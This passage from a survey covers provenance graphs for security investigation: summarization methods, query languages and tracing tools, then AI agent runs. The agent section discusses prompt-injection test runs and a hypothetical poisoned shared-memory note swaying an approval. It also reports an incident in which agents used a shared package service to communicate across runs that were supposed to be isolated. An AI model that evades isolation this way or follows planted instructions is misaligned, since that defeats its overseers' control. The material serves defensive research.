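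In *Optimizing User Views for Workflows*, Biton, Davidson and colleagues describe a method in which the user marks the tasks that matter and the software then groups tasks into composite tasks. Each composite contains at most one marked task, which gives the composite its meaning. The grouping must also preserve the dependencies between marked tasks.

A workflow might run five tasks in a row to download sequences, convert their format, align them, remove gaps and build an evolutionary tree. A biologist who marks only the alignment and the tree gets a view with two composite tasks. A colleague who suspects an error in the format conversion can mark that task too and get three composite tasks. In *Generating sound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, Liu, Davidson and Chen (2011) combine this approach with the work on soundness by building the smallest sound view around the tasks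 a user has marked.

This works well when people designed the process in advance and know what its tasks do. Someone investigating a break-in has no such plan and often cannot tell which processes matter until near the end.

### Grouping nodes with similar histories

Another approach groups similar nodes, wherever they are in the graph. In SNAP, a method by Tian and colleagues, the user chooses attributes and relationships, and the method forms the fewest groups whose members all match on them. SNAP would keep *b*₁ and *b*₂ apart if the user chose the relationship between *b*₂ and *c*, which *b*₁ lacks. A variant called k-SNAP could merge the two because it lets the user set the number of groups and requires only most members of a group to share a relationship.

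SNAP compares only direct relationships. *Aggregation by Provenance Types* (Moreau, 2015) extends the comparison to paths of up to *k* steps. At level 0, a node's type is either one of the three basic PROV types (entity, activity or agent) or a type defined by the user. Each further level adds one step of history, so a level 1 type might be "an activity that used an entity". The method groups nodes that have the same types at every level from 0 to *k*, and counts the original nodes and edges represented by each node and edge of the summary.

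Suppose the four nodes in the earlier example are all files, with *b*₁ derived from *a* and *c* derived from *b*₂. At level 0, the method puts all four in one group with an edge to itself. At level 1, it groups *b*₁ and *c* as files derived from another file, and *a* and *b*₂ as files with no recorded source. This summary has one edge with a count of 2. It creates no false path from *a* to *c*, but a reader cannot tell which file came from which.

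An edge from a group to itself can also stand for a chain of any length. PROV does not allow a file to derive from itself, so Moreau warns that such an edge means only that one member of the group derived from another.

Moreau tested the method on six provenance graphs, including records from a disaster-response game, a brain-imaging workflow and a project in which volunteers mapped evacuation routes. With *k* = 2, most groups of entities and activities shrank to between a third and a tenth of their original number. The exception was a record of people editing a document, whose steps were too irregular to group. Raising *k* separates more nodes, up to a limit that depends on the graph. In the brain-imaging workflow, no value of *k* could separate three images that had gone through identical steps. Computing time grows linearly with the number of nodes but can grow exponentially with *k*.

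Moreau also discussed the summary of the mapping project with the expert who had produced its provenance. The counts drew attention to an unusual edge, a vote against a set of routes that came from a vote on a single route. This occurred because rejecting one route also rejected the set containing it. But the summary had also merged two different activities, voting on a building and drawing a route. Both used a building and involved a user following a plan, and because the plans had no recorded history, the method treated the two activities as the same. The expert could spot this mistake using knowledge of the project that an outside reader would lack.

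### DepComm: programs that work together

*DEPCOMM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) groups processes that work together on a task into "communities". In one of the paper's staged attacks, a script called "leak" collected sensitive files and started four programs to archive, compress, encrypt and upload them, one program for each step. These processes have the same parent and pass data to one another through files, so DepComm puts them in one community.

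The tool starts with a backward trace from a point of interest. It merges repeated edges between the same two nodes and removes files that no process wrote to during the period. Then it takes many random walks through the graph. Eight rules keep these walks among processes that cooperate. For instance, after moving from a child process up to its parent, a walk continues to another child only if both children used the same file or network connection. If no other child did, the walk turns back.

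DepComm next applies a technique from language processing that gives words similar numerical representations if they appear near the same other words. DepComm uses it to give similar representations to processes that appear in the same walks, then groups these processes into communities with a clustering algorithm. Finally, it adds files and network connections to the communities of the processes that used them.

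A process or file can belong to several communities, and DepComm gives each community its own copy of a shared node. It draws an edge from one copy to another only if information began flowing into the first copy before the flow out of the second ended. This removes some false paths between communities.

Within each community, DepComm merges repeated activity. A command shell in the leak case had started Python 12 times and a text editor 13 times to work on the same files. Merging the repetitions cut that community from 108 edges to 33.

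Each community's summary gives its main process, its time span and its most important information paths. To find these paths, DepComm pairs every node where information enters the community with every node where it leaves, and takes the longest path between them that repeats no node. It scores each path by averaging four numbers between 0 and 1:

- point of interest: 1 if the path contains it, and 0 otherwise
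- ends: 1 if the path starts and ends with a process, ½ if only one end is a process, and 0 if neither is
- uniqueness: the average, over the path's file events, of 1 divided by the number of communities in which the event occurs
- time: the path's time span divided by the community's

The best path in the leak community runs from the script through the four programs to the outside address and scores 0.82. A similar path scores lower, at 0.71, largely because it starts with one of the stolen files instead of the script.

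Xu and colleagues tested DepComm on 14 attacks. They staged six on Linux machines with ten active users and took the other eight from a DARPA exercise. Together, the logs held about 150 million events.

| Stage | Average per attack |
|---|---|
| Backward trace | 5,026 nodes, 546,192 edges |
| After merging edges and removing unchanged files | 1,302 nodes, 7,553 edges |
| Communities | 18.4 communities |
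| Best two paths from every community | 89 edges |
| The attack itself | 24 nodes, 38 edges |

The number of communities ranged from 4 to 48, so every overview was within the engineers' limit of 50 nodes. After compression, each community still contained an average of 15.7 nodes and 32.1 edges. Someone who opened them all would have to read close to 300 nodes.

In the leak case, an investigator starts with the community that contains the upload. Five other communities lead into it. Four are ordinary work sessions that produced or transferred files the attacker later stole, and the fifth ends by starting the leak script. The fifth leads back to another community, in which the attacker installed a back door. Xu and colleagues found the 35 events of the attack after inspecting 53 nodes and eight paths in a graph that originally had 1,038 nodes.

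DepComm's communities closely matched a division that the researchers had made by hand, with an F1 score of 94.1 percent. (The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of a tool's answers that are correct.) This was on average 2.29 times the score of nine general methods for finding communities. But the hand-made division used the same definition of cooperating processes as DepComm, and the other methods did not. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether another analyst would have chosen the same groups.

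The researchers also judged for themselves that two paths per community were enough to reveal every attack, and did not test the summaries on other analysts. Producing a summary took about 19 minutes on average, most of it spent running the random walks and learning representations from them.

### WATSON: many instances of the same behavior

DepComm would still show an employee's 20 program compilations as separate activities if they took place in different sessions. WATSON (Zeng, Chua et al., 2021) groups them as instances of one behavior and shows an analyst a single example.

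To do this without a list of rules, WATSON infers the meaning of events from their context. It writes each event as a source, an action and a target, such as a compiler reading "a.c". It then learns a list of 64 numbers, or vector, for each element, so that

source + action ≈ target.

If the same compiler also reads "b.c", the two files must have similar vectors, because both are close to the same sum. The file names do not affect the calculation, so WATSON can recognize that temporary files with random names play the same role in different compilations.

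WATSON next identifies individual behaviors by tracing forward from each file or network connection in a user's session. It stops at items that tend to cause dependency explosion, such as the command history and Firefox. It removes routine events and combines the vectors of the rest, giving each event *e* the weight

*w*(*e*) = log(*S*/*S*ₑ),

where *S* is the number of sessions and *S*ₑ is the number that contain the event. An event found in one of 1,000 sessions thus gets about ten times the weight of an event found in half of them. Finally, WATSON clusters behaviors whose combined vectors have a similarity of at least 0.85. The analyst labels the most typical member of each cluster, and WATSON reuses the label when similar behavior appears again.

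In one example, an employee who wants to steal a secret document renames it as a program file, tries to compile it and uploads it to a code-sharing site, using the same tools as in normal work. WATSON distinguishes this from ordinary programming because the compilation fails, so no data flows from the document to a finished program. An employee who hid the text in a comment inside a working program would remove that difference.

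The main test covered 17 everyday behaviors and eight attacks in 5,280 sessions. WATSON's average F1 score was 92.8 percent. It missed 4 of the 80 sessions that contained attacks and wrongly matched 2 of 5,200 harmless sessions to an attack. Some other errors were trivial, such as confusing two users whose work differed only in the editor they used, vi or its successor Vim.

In the sessions with attacks, keeping only the representative behaviors reduced the number of events 134-fold on average. The largest reduction was 284-fold, from 550,281 events to about 1,900, in a session where an insider damaged files and tried to hide it among ordinary activity. An analyst would not need to read all the remaining events to recognize the behaviors, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure how long analysts took or whether their conclusions were correct.

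### HERCULE: entries from several logs

Evidence of one attack is often spread over several logs. A browser's log may show the download of a malicious program, while the system's audit log shows the program reading a private file. *HERCULE* (Pei, Gu and colleagues, 2016) builds a graph in which each node is an entry from one of up to six kinds of logs. These logs record website lookups, web requests, network connections, new processes, file access and logins.

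HERCULE compares every pair of entries on 29 yes-or-no features. One is whether the entries happened close together in time, and another is whether the address returned by a website lookup matches the destination of a later connection. If at least one feature is true, the two entries get an edge with the weight

*w* = α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + … + α₂₉*d*₂₉,

where *d*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is true and 0 if it is false. HERCULE learns the values of α from attacks that people have already labeled, so that edges within an attack tend to weigh more than edges between attack entries and harmless ones.

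HERCULE then looks for communities of entries that are more heavily connected to each other than chance would produce. Every entry starts as its own community and moves to whichever neighboring community improves the result most. HERCULE then merges each community into a single node and repeats the process. If a community contains an entry flagged by a malware scanner or a list of dangerous websites, HERCULE treats the whole community as part of the attack.

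The edges have no direction and show only that two entries have something in common. A community therefore groups related evidence, but the investigator still has to work out the order of events, mostly from their times.

When Pei and colleagues recreated 15 real attacks, HERCULE classified 81 to 90 percent of log entries correctly. In a two-week test that mixed three attacks with ordinary computer use, it classified 73.6 percent correctly. It wrongly flagged only 1.26 percent of the harmless entries in that test, so the attack entries it missed must have made up at least a quarter of all entries tested. Pei and colleagues call the rate of missed entries "not negligible" and say they prioritized avoiding false alarms. An investigator could use HERCULE's community as a starting point, but it may not contain the whole attack.

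### Rare events in ordinary groups

The methods differ in how much control they give the reader and in what they leave out of view.

| Method | Who sets the level of detail | How a reader can see more | What the summary hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| User views (ZOOM) | The user, by marking tasks | Mark more tasks | Steps the user did not mark |
| SNAP | The user, by choosing attributes and relationships | Choose more of them | Differences in anything the user did not choose |
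| Aggregation by provenance types | The user, by setting *k* | Raise *k* or define more types | Which member of a group is linked to which |
| DepComm | The software sets the number of communities; the reader sets the number of paths | Open a community or list more paths | Lower-ranked paths |
| WATSON | The analyst, through the similarity threshold | Look at other members of a cluster | How the other members differ from the example |
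| HERCULE | The software, guided by past attacks | Read the log entries in a community | The direction of influence |

Being able to open a group helps only if the reader has a reason to open it. Suppose a program reads 999 ordinary files and one file of passwords. If the graph records them all as entities with no earlier history, aggregation by provenance types produces one node with a count of 1,000. Giving password files their own type would produce separate counts of 999 and 1, and the 1 would stand out, but someone would have to define that type before knowing what the attacker took.

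DepComm merges files that the same set of processes accessed, so it could also combine the 1,000 files into one node. It keeps their names in the node's details, where a reader could find the password file by searching. Its ranking of paths could also place a brief theft low. A path that takes ten seconds in a community lasting eight hours scores almost zero for duration. If the path also does not include the point of interest, its total score cannot exceed about 0.5, while an ordinary path that spans all eight hours can reach 0.75.

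WATSON gives rare events more weight, which makes this mistake less likely, but many common events can still outweigh one rare event. Ten events that each occur in half of all sessions together weigh about as much as one that occurs in one session in 1,000. The clusters also depend on the similarity threshold. In the DARPA data, lowering it from 0.85 to 0.75 would have put two different attacks in one cluster because both scanned the network for other machines.

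At 0.85, WATSON clustered one DARPA attack with harmless behavior. A user had downloaded and opened a malicious email attachment, but the attack failed. Zeng and colleagues consider the grouping reasonable because the recorded activity looked like someone checking email. It probably is reasonable for an investigator asking what damage the attacker did. But a security team that wanted to know who had opened the attachment would have to search the cluster for that case, and the typical example would not help them find it.

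Another tool can mark suspicious events so they remain visible in the summary. Xu and colleagues combined DepComm with HOLMES, which recognized 35 of the 37 communities that contained part of an attack. It missed one in which an employee installed altered software from the company's own server, and another in which a compiler read a malicious file. Both lay between communities that HOLMES recognized, so a reader following the attack from one to the next would have found them. A missed community with no suspicious neighbors would be much harder to find.

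## Asking the graph questions instead of reading it

A summary graph can hide a password file in a group of 1,000 files. An investigator who suspects a theft can instead query the full record for programs that read a password file. Software does the search, so the investigator reads only the matching events.

A query can describe a pattern, such as a program that reads an archive and then sends data over the network. It can also put conditions on a trace. Suppose someone finds a wrong figure in a spreadsheet saved at 15:00 and asks which network addresses could have influenced the file in the previous hour, ignoring system libraries. The software works backward through the log, as BackTracker does, and applies the conditions as it goes.

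| Time | Event | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | The spreadsheet program writes the file | Adds the program |
| 14:50 | The spreadsheet program reads a data file | Adds the data file |
| 14:45 | The spreadsheet program loads a system library | Ignores the library, as instructed |
| 14:35 | A download program receives data from address A | Ignores it, since the download program is not in the graph yet |
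| 14:30 | The download program writes the data file | Adds the download program |
| 14:28 | The download program receives data from address B | Adds B |
| 14:10 | An update program writes the system library | Ignores it, since the library is not in the graph |
| 14:05 | The update program receives data from address C | Ignores it |
| 13:20 | The download program receives data from address D | Ignores it, since it is more than an hour old |

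The query returns only address B. Data from A arrived too late to affect the file, but C and D could both have influenced it and are missing only because the query's conditions exclude them. If someone had used C to tamper with the library, this short, readable answer would be misleading.

### Languages for writing queries

General query languages are good at finding patterns. Cypher, the language of the graph database Neo4j, lets a user describe a few connected nodes and returns every match. Tracing is harder to express because whether an event belongs in a trace depends on the times of events already found. Shao and colleagues needed 32 Cypher queries to match the result of one query in ProGQL, their extension of Cypher.

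ProGQL adds commands for tracing under conditions, weighting edges and combining traces from several alerts. Its evaluation used queries for 14 attacks, with an average of about 19 million events to search per attack. The queries used 5 gigabytes of memory on average, finished within 224 seconds and kept every step of the attacks. DepImpact took about as long but used eight times as much memory, because it loads all the events before it starts.

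General-purpose query languages can also be a poor fit outside security. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes software that uses PROV records to explain automated decisions. Its explanations need details stored on the graph's edges, such as how one item derived from another, and SPARQL and Cypher do not readily support PROV's data model. The project therefore extended an existing database engine and gave it its own query language.

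Gao, Xiao and colleagues designed *AIQL*, a language for querying audit data, because existing query systems could not express key features of attacks. They tested it on 2.5 billion events from 150 computers. A related language, SAQL, checks events as they arrive and can flag unusual behavior, such as a program that suddenly sends far more data than before. Shao and colleagues say that both languages can find patterns and anomalies but cannot express a trace that extends step by step from edges already found.

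CamQuery, which Pasquier and colleagues introduced in 2018, also evaluates queries as events arrive. It can run them inside the operating system, so a query can block an action such as sending out confidential data. But someone has to write the query before the event happens, whereas an investigator with a stored graph can ask new questions afterward.

### Showing results before a trace finishes

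Investigators often can't tell which conditions they need until they have seen part of the graph. In *APTrace*, Gui, Li and colleagues describe a phishing attack in which a malicious Excel file installed a program that searched for passwords and later copied a sensitive database. A full backward trace from the alert took more than four hours and returned about 30,750 nodes. Many were harmless, such as shared code libraries, and an analyst could have excluded them after seeing a few minutes of results.

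A time limit does not reliably solve the problem. The events that influenced a file or process tend to cluster in time, so a search may find almost nothing for a long time and then a great deal at once. When the limit expires, the graph may be too small to suggest useful conditions or already too large to read.

APTrace divides the search into time windows and updates the graph as it goes. The analyst can pause the trace, change the conditions and resume, and the tool reuses earlier results where it can. In one example, an analyst writes a script to trace backward from a sensitive document, with a time limit of ten minutes. The first version of the script finds nothing interesting. The second requires paths to pass through one of two suspicious programs, and the third also excludes Windows File Explorer. With the third version, the analyst finds the suspicious network address within the limit.

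In tests on real attacks, analysts' conditions removed more than 99.5 percent of the irrelevant events. The time windows shortened the longest 1 percent of waits between updates by a factor of 57.

Gui and colleagues warn against applying such exclusions automatically. An attacker can insert malicious code into File Explorer while it is running, so a tool that always ignored File Explorer would miss the attack. In their example, analysts exclude the code libraries only after confirming that nobody has made suspicious changes to them.

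### Provexa: alternating between searching and tracing

Tsegai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Efficient Attack Investigation via Human-in-the-Loop Security Analysis*, present Provexa, a system that combines pattern searches with tracing. Its language, ProvQL, gives the investigator control over both. A search specifies the types and names of nodes, how they connect and how much time may pass between events. A trace specifies a starting point, a direction, what to exclude and how far to go. For example, this query traces backward from an earlier result on one machine and leaves out a code editor:

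`g1 = back track poi1 from db(host1) exclude nodes where name like "vscode"`

The investigator can then search or trace within the saved result, g1, or combine it with other saved results. Provexa's website demonstrates this with a data theft involving two machines, whose graphs contain 100,524 nodes and 154,353 edges.

| Query | What the investigator asks | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the first machine, did the transfer program curl read an archive and start sending data within a second? | It sent out an archive called "sensitive_data.tar" |
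| 2 | Where did the archive come from? | Another program had copied it from the second machine |
| 3 | How did it originate on the second machine? | A program had packed two files of account and password data |
| 4 | What led to the curl process? | A graph of its possible causes |
| 5 | Which process in that graph read data from the attacker's address? | The web server, which was probably the way in |
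| 6 | In the combined results of queries 2 and 4, what followed from the web server? | The path from the break-in to the theft |

The attack itself involved 20 nodes and 20 edges. Each answer included a specific detail, such as a file name or an address, that the investigator could ask about next. But the first query already specified the program and the type of file, so the investigator needed a good lead to begin.

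### How Provexa runs a query

A database can run a whole trace as one recursive query, which keeps calling itself to find earlier events. Provexa instead sends a series of small queries. Provexa's *Appendix* follows a trace from a process that ran a script called "freemem.sh". The first query finds that process, the second finds its three immediate sources, the third finds more than 100 sources of those, and the fourth finds only two sources further back. Each query took about 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds, while the recursive version took about 31 milliseconds.

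For a pattern search, Provexa starts with the part that should have the fewest matches. It favors parts with many conditions and searches for file events later because they are more common than process or network events. In one malware case, it first found the only matching process and then looked only for files that process had affected. This took 121.8 milliseconds, about half as long as a single query.

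Yang, Liu and colleagues described an earlier version of the system in *ZEBRA* (2022). In a 2024 revision, they renamed it Raptor and compared its average speed with that of equivalent queries in Cypher and in SQL, the standard language for databases of tables. The traces in this test went back at most three steps.

| Task | Raptor | SQL or Cypher |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing, compared with SQL | 2.8 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
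| Tracing, compared with Cypher | 3.4 seconds | 192.4 seconds |
| Searching a database, compared with SQL | 0.149 seconds | 0.158 seconds |
| Searching a database, compared with Cypher | 0.075 seconds | 0.080 seconds |

Cypher was slow at tracing because it collected every path before checking event times. Its average excludes two traces that hit the 30-minute limit. Raptor's searches took one or two milliseconds when it kept the previous result in memory, which makes it practical to ask many small questions in a row.

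Raptor was usually much faster than SQL at tracing, but one large case dominates its average. Raptor took 65.7 seconds to trace that case, while SQL took 7.4. In the other 25 cases, Raptor averaged about 0.3 seconds and SQL about 11.5. After the researchers tuned the database for three sample cases, Provexa traced about 50 times as fast as plain SQL, but its searches took about 19 percent longer.

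### How small the answers were

Yang and colleagues tested Raptor on 26 attacks with a combined 56 million events. Its final graphs averaged 14 nodes and 37 edges. All but one were under the engineers' limit of 50 nodes, and the exception was for an attack that involved 107 nodes. On average, about 17 percent of the events in a graph were irrelevant, and 5 percent of the attack's events were missing.

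DepImpact missed 40 percent on average in the same test, but had missed none in Fang and colleagues' own test. Yang and colleagues had to rebuild the tool, and its results depend heavily on how many possible starting points the user sets it to follow.

The comparison also favored Raptor because the researchers wrote its queries themselves and had staged 23 of the 26 attacks. The small graphs show that ProvQL can isolate an attack when the investigator chooses good conditions, but not how often someone who has never seen the attack would choose them.

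A user study of ten people with security backgrounds and SQL experience provides some evidence on this. They investigated attacks using both ProvQL and SQL. To succeed, they had to identify specific facts, such as the attacker's address, so the study measured correct answers as well as opinions. In the hardest case, they averaged 16 minutes and three queries with ProvQL, while only a third of those using SQL finished within 45 minutes. In an easier case, they averaged four minutes with ProvQL and six with SQL.

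Participants did the two more complex cases twice, once in each language, so they already knew the attack the second time. They also received a description of each case and a list of facts to find. The study therefore supports ProvQL as a way to express a question, but provides less evidence about whether people can work out what to ask. It also did not compare querying with reading a graph.

### When a query misses something

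An empty result may mean that nothing happened or that the query was too narrow. In the data theft above, the first query allowed one second between reading the archive and sending it. If curl had sent the archive two seconds after reading it, the query would have found nothing. It would also have missed a theft that used a different program.

Exclusions can remove evidence even when the query returns results. In one of the 26 attacks, a user cracked a password file and logged in as someone else. Yang and colleagues excluded a compression program because it had many irrelevant events, and the resulting graph missed 6 of the attack's 16 events. In a data-theft case, Raptor's graph missed 10 of 21 events. Someone without a record of the true attack would have had no direct way to notice the missing events.

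Iteration helps because the investigator can relax one condition at a time. In the spreadsheet example, extending the period to two hours would reveal address D, and including system libraries would reveal C. The examples from APTrace and Provexa show how this can uncover an attack, but in both, the investigator starts from a suspicious event. Iteration is less useful when an early answer looks complete, because the investigator then has no reason to ask again.

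Some query tools require less knowledge of the graph. *Understanding Data Science Lifecycle Provenance via Graph Segmentation and Summarization* describes one for data-science projects. The user names a source, such as today's data file, and a destination, such as today's result, and can limit the search by time, authorship or number of steps. The software then finds what contributed to the result within those limits. The user has to choose the source and destination but doesn't have to know what lies between them.

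### Taking questions from threat reports

Investigators can use security companies' published reports on past attacks to decide what to look for. Poirot, a tool that Milajerdi and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with a small graph of the attack described in a report. The graph might show a browser saving a file that then runs and contacts an outside server. Poirot searches the provenance graph for a similar pattern and accepts an approximate match if it scores high enough. In tests with public incident reports and a DARPA exercise, it found attacks within minutes in graphs with millions of nodes.

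Yang and colleagues point out that Poirot stops at the first acceptable match, so it may miss important events in other matches. They also cite later studies that found it slow on large graphs. Newer tools such as *ProvG-Searcher* (2023) use machine learning to compare graphs. According to Yang and colleagues, these tools can detect that a pattern is present but cannot identify which events match it.

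The main attack queries in *ProvG-Searcher*'s tests came from logs of the attacks. A written report is likely to be less complete than those logs, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the tool would work with queries based on reports.

Software can also turn a threat report into a query. ThreatRaptor, which Gao and colleagues presented in 2021, extracts files, addresses and actions from the text and writes a query to search for them. Yang and colleagues suggest, as future work, software that would propose ProvQL queries based on both threat reports and the investigation so far, for the analyst to edit. Such queries could help an investigator remember to check for a known technique, but finding an attack that nobody has described would still depend on the investigator's own questions.

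## What changes when the run is made by AI agents

Every method so far depends on the edges in the graph. In a run by AI agents, the most doubtful edges are those that pass through a language model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual agent loop. The software sends the conversation so far to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The text the model receives each time is its context window.

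A log of these calls records the input and output, but not which parts of the input shaped the output. The browser that read twenty websites and wrote one file posed the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, concludes that the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output depends on every source it received data from.

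Treating each call as a separate execution unit does not help, because every call receives the whole conversation again. If an agent reads one new item before each output, its recorded dependencies grow as fast as those of the unsplit mail filter.

In one respect, a model call is easier to study than an ordinary process, which keeps information in memory that an audit log doesn't cover. A model call normally starts with only its training and the text in its context window, so software can save that text and later repeat the call with one item removed.

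### A purchase by four agents

A hypothetical company uses four agents to buy 40 office chairs. A manager sends a request to a researcher, which sends a report to a cost analyst. The analyst sends a recommendation to a compliance checker, which sends an approval to a buyer. Each agent's context window contains only the message it received and the results of its own tool calls.

The table counts edges from the items an agent receives to its outputs. Under the conservative rule, each output depends on every item the agent received before it. The last column counts only explicit references, where an output repeats a web address, product code, supplier number or account number. Each of these edges starts from the first item in the agent's context that contained the repeated text.

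| Agent | Items received, in order | Outputs | Conservative rule | Explicit references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Request, search results, three supplier pages, product review | Five tool calls, report | 21 | 7 |
| Analyst | Report, past orders, delivery prices | Two tool calls, recommendation | 6 | 2 |
| Compliance checker | Recommendation, purchasing policy, note from shared memory | Two tool calls, approval | 6 | 2 |
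| Buyer | Approval, account record | One tool call, order | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 14 outputs | 36 | 14 |

The researcher's seven explicit references are the four page addresses it took from the search results and the product codes it copied from three supplier pages. Both counts leave out the edges between each tool call and its result, though a trace would follow them.

Suppose the compliance checker approved the order only because the note in shared memory says this supplier needs no competing quotes, but the approval repeats nothing from the note. Under the conservative rule, a backward trace from the order reaches all 11 items that came from outside the four agents, including the note. If the graph includes only explicit references, the trace reaches five of them: the account record, the three supplier pages and the search results. It misses the manager's request and the note, which was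 the reason for the approval.

Shared memory can extend the trace into other runs. If another agent wrote the note months earlier with 30 items in its context, the conservative rule adds all 30, which brings the order to 41 possible sources. Messages extend the trace within a run. The buyer never saw the product review but still depends on it through three messages.

Summaries of earlier context are harder to interpret. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software may replace older messages with a model-written summary. The graph then has fewer edges, because later outputs depend on one summary instead of many messages. But the summary depends on everything it replaced, so a backward trace still reaches all the original items. If the summary omits a product code or web address, the explicit references that relied on it disappear.

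### Recording edges and recovering them

PROV-AGENT, a system by Souza and colleagues, records edges while the agents run. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool, and the software saves the tool's inputs and outputs every time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. The graph also includes ordinary computing tasks, so an investigator can trace an agent's decision back through its prompt to a sensor reading.

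The PROV-AGENT paper's example is a system under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, and an agent chooses one. A run can have thousands of steps, and the agent's context includes its earlier decisions, so a mistake can carry over from layer to layer. Under the conservative rule that an output depends on every earlier input, the decision for layer 1,000 would depend on 999 earlier decisions and on data from all 1,000 layers. PROV-AGENT would show that this information reached the agent's model, but not which parts the model used.

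Many developers have logs from agents that they did not instrument in this way. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that builds a graph from such a log after the run. It collects identifying text from each tool result, such as file names and web addresses, and adds an edge when a later call uses the same text. Looser matches, such as shared search terms or table columns, become candidate edges. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and are consistent with the order of events.

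AgentTrails keeps exact edges, inferred candidates and the model's changes separate. Readers can look only at exact edges when they need strong evidence, and include the rest when they are searching for a lead.

The prototype can also join several runs into one graph, which helps because agents may do the same task in different ways. It compares two tool calls, κ*ᵢ* and κ*ⱼ*, with the score

*S*(κ*ᵢ*, κ*ⱼ*) = Σ *w*ₘ *s*ₘ(κ*ᵢ*, κ*ⱼ*).

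Each *s*ₘ rates how similar the calls are on one feature, such as the tool's name or the structure of its inputs, from 0 to 1, and the weights *w*ₘ add up to 1. Similar calls become a single node. In a gene-analysis example, Wu and colleagues joined the three highest-scoring runs of a task. The best run took a direct path from the data to the result, while the other two made extra calls that branched off that path.

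A joined graph is a kind of summary graph, so it can show a path that no single run followed. AgentTrails reduces this risk by recording which runs contributed to each node and edge.

There is still little evidence about how accurate the recovered edges are. Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependency edges by hand in 10 traces. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures, and they have not tested the method on very long traces.

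Exact matching cannot detect influence that leaves no copied text or value, and a larger test would not change that. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links a tool result to a later call only if the reused text appeared in no other result, which avoids some ambiguous matches. It still treats the link as a record of reuse, not proof of a causal link. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) links each value in a tool call to the user prompt or tool results that supplied it, and treats values from unknown sources as hostile. Neither kind of link would show that the supplier note changed the compliance checker's decision, because no value was copied from the note.

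### How far apart causes and effects are

Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, studied 360 test runs in which agents encountered malicious instructions. They measured how many steps in the log separated each instruction from a later sensitive action, such as sending an email. The median distance across 454 pairs was 23 steps.

Adding edges for saved notes, reused identifiers, tool calls made together, and calls and their results reduced the median distance to 12 steps and brought 440 of the 454 pairs closer. For example, if an agent saves a note at step 6 and reads it at step 24, the two events are 18 steps apart in the log but adjacent in the graph. An investigator who read only the last ten steps before an action could easily miss its source.

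A short path did not mean an attack had worked. Two of the four models resisted almost every attack, and the size of the shortcut did not reliably predict whether attacks on the other two succeeded. Hossain and Haldar therefore describe the paths as possible routes of influence.

In a second set of tests, based on banking tasks, the median distance in the log was only five steps. These figures come from test suites, so they are weak evidence of how long agents' traces are in everyday use. The 3D-printing workflow suggests that some could be far longer.

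### What influenced an output and what supports it

Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influenced an output and what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a document can support a claim even if the agent never read it. In the purchasing example, the note influenced the approval, but it supports the approval only if the company's policy allows the exemption. A provenance graph can help identify what influenced the approval, but checking whether the note supports it requires comparing the contents of the note and the policy, a task closely related to linking claims to evidence.

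Wang and colleagues also distinguish what a step used from what it depended on, since a step "may consume ten artifacts and depend on one". An ordinary log can show use, but showing dependence requires changing or removing an item and rerunning the step, or tracking how the information moved. More detailed logging does not solve this, so they recommend making steps replayable before trying to record every word separately.

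The survey labels each edge by its source. Instrumented edges come directly from the running software, inferred edges from later analysis by a person or model, and declared edges from the agent's own account. Declared edges are the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use.

Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmarks and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance across evidence, tools, memory and recovery from errors. Neither of the two memory benchmarks checks whether a stored item can be traced to its source. The survey may have missed relevant work because it started from 15 chosen publications and followed their citations. The researchers also rated the benchmarks without an independent second reviewer.

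Building a complete benchmark would be difficult because people can disagree about the correct graph. One person might count a document as a dependency if it was present but unnecessary, and another might not. A tool's score against a single hand-marked graph therefore partly measures whether the tool agrees with the person who marked the graph. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting several possible graphs or giving less weight to disputed edges.

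### Fresh contexts as execution units

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent that starts with a fresh context, and that context then acts as an execution unit. The purchasing example uses separate contexts, and the four agents' 14 outputs have 36 edges under the conservative rule. If all four agents had shared one conversation, there would have been 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 edges.

However, the order would still have the same 11 possible sources, because the messages connect the contexts. Splitting helped the mail filter more because its messages were independent, whereas here each agent's work feeds into the next agent's. Separate contexts would help more with a question about an intermediate result. For instance, if a sub-agent received only one supplier's page and returned a price, the investigator could trace that price without considering the other two pages.

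A sub-agent's answer can also carry less information than the text it read. Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, applies this idea. It can store a tool result under a variable name so that the main model sees only the name. To get information from the result, the main model can query a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. A supplier's page could then change the price that reaches the researcher but could not add an instruction to the researcher's context. The edge remains in the graph, but the answer's fixed format limits what could have passed along it.

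With suitable security rules, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents that use tools. Under those rules, with GPT-4o it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent, and with o1 it completed 16 percent more. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3 percent. Some tasks do not fit this design well because the agent has to read the content before it can choose its next step, such as completing everything on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues tested security and task completion but did not test whether the resulting graphs were easier to read.

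Fresh contexts also do not guarantee isolation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents at OpenAI, during internal training and evaluation, used a shared software package service to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate. A graph that treated those runs as independent would have missed real edges between them.

### Labels for untrusted data

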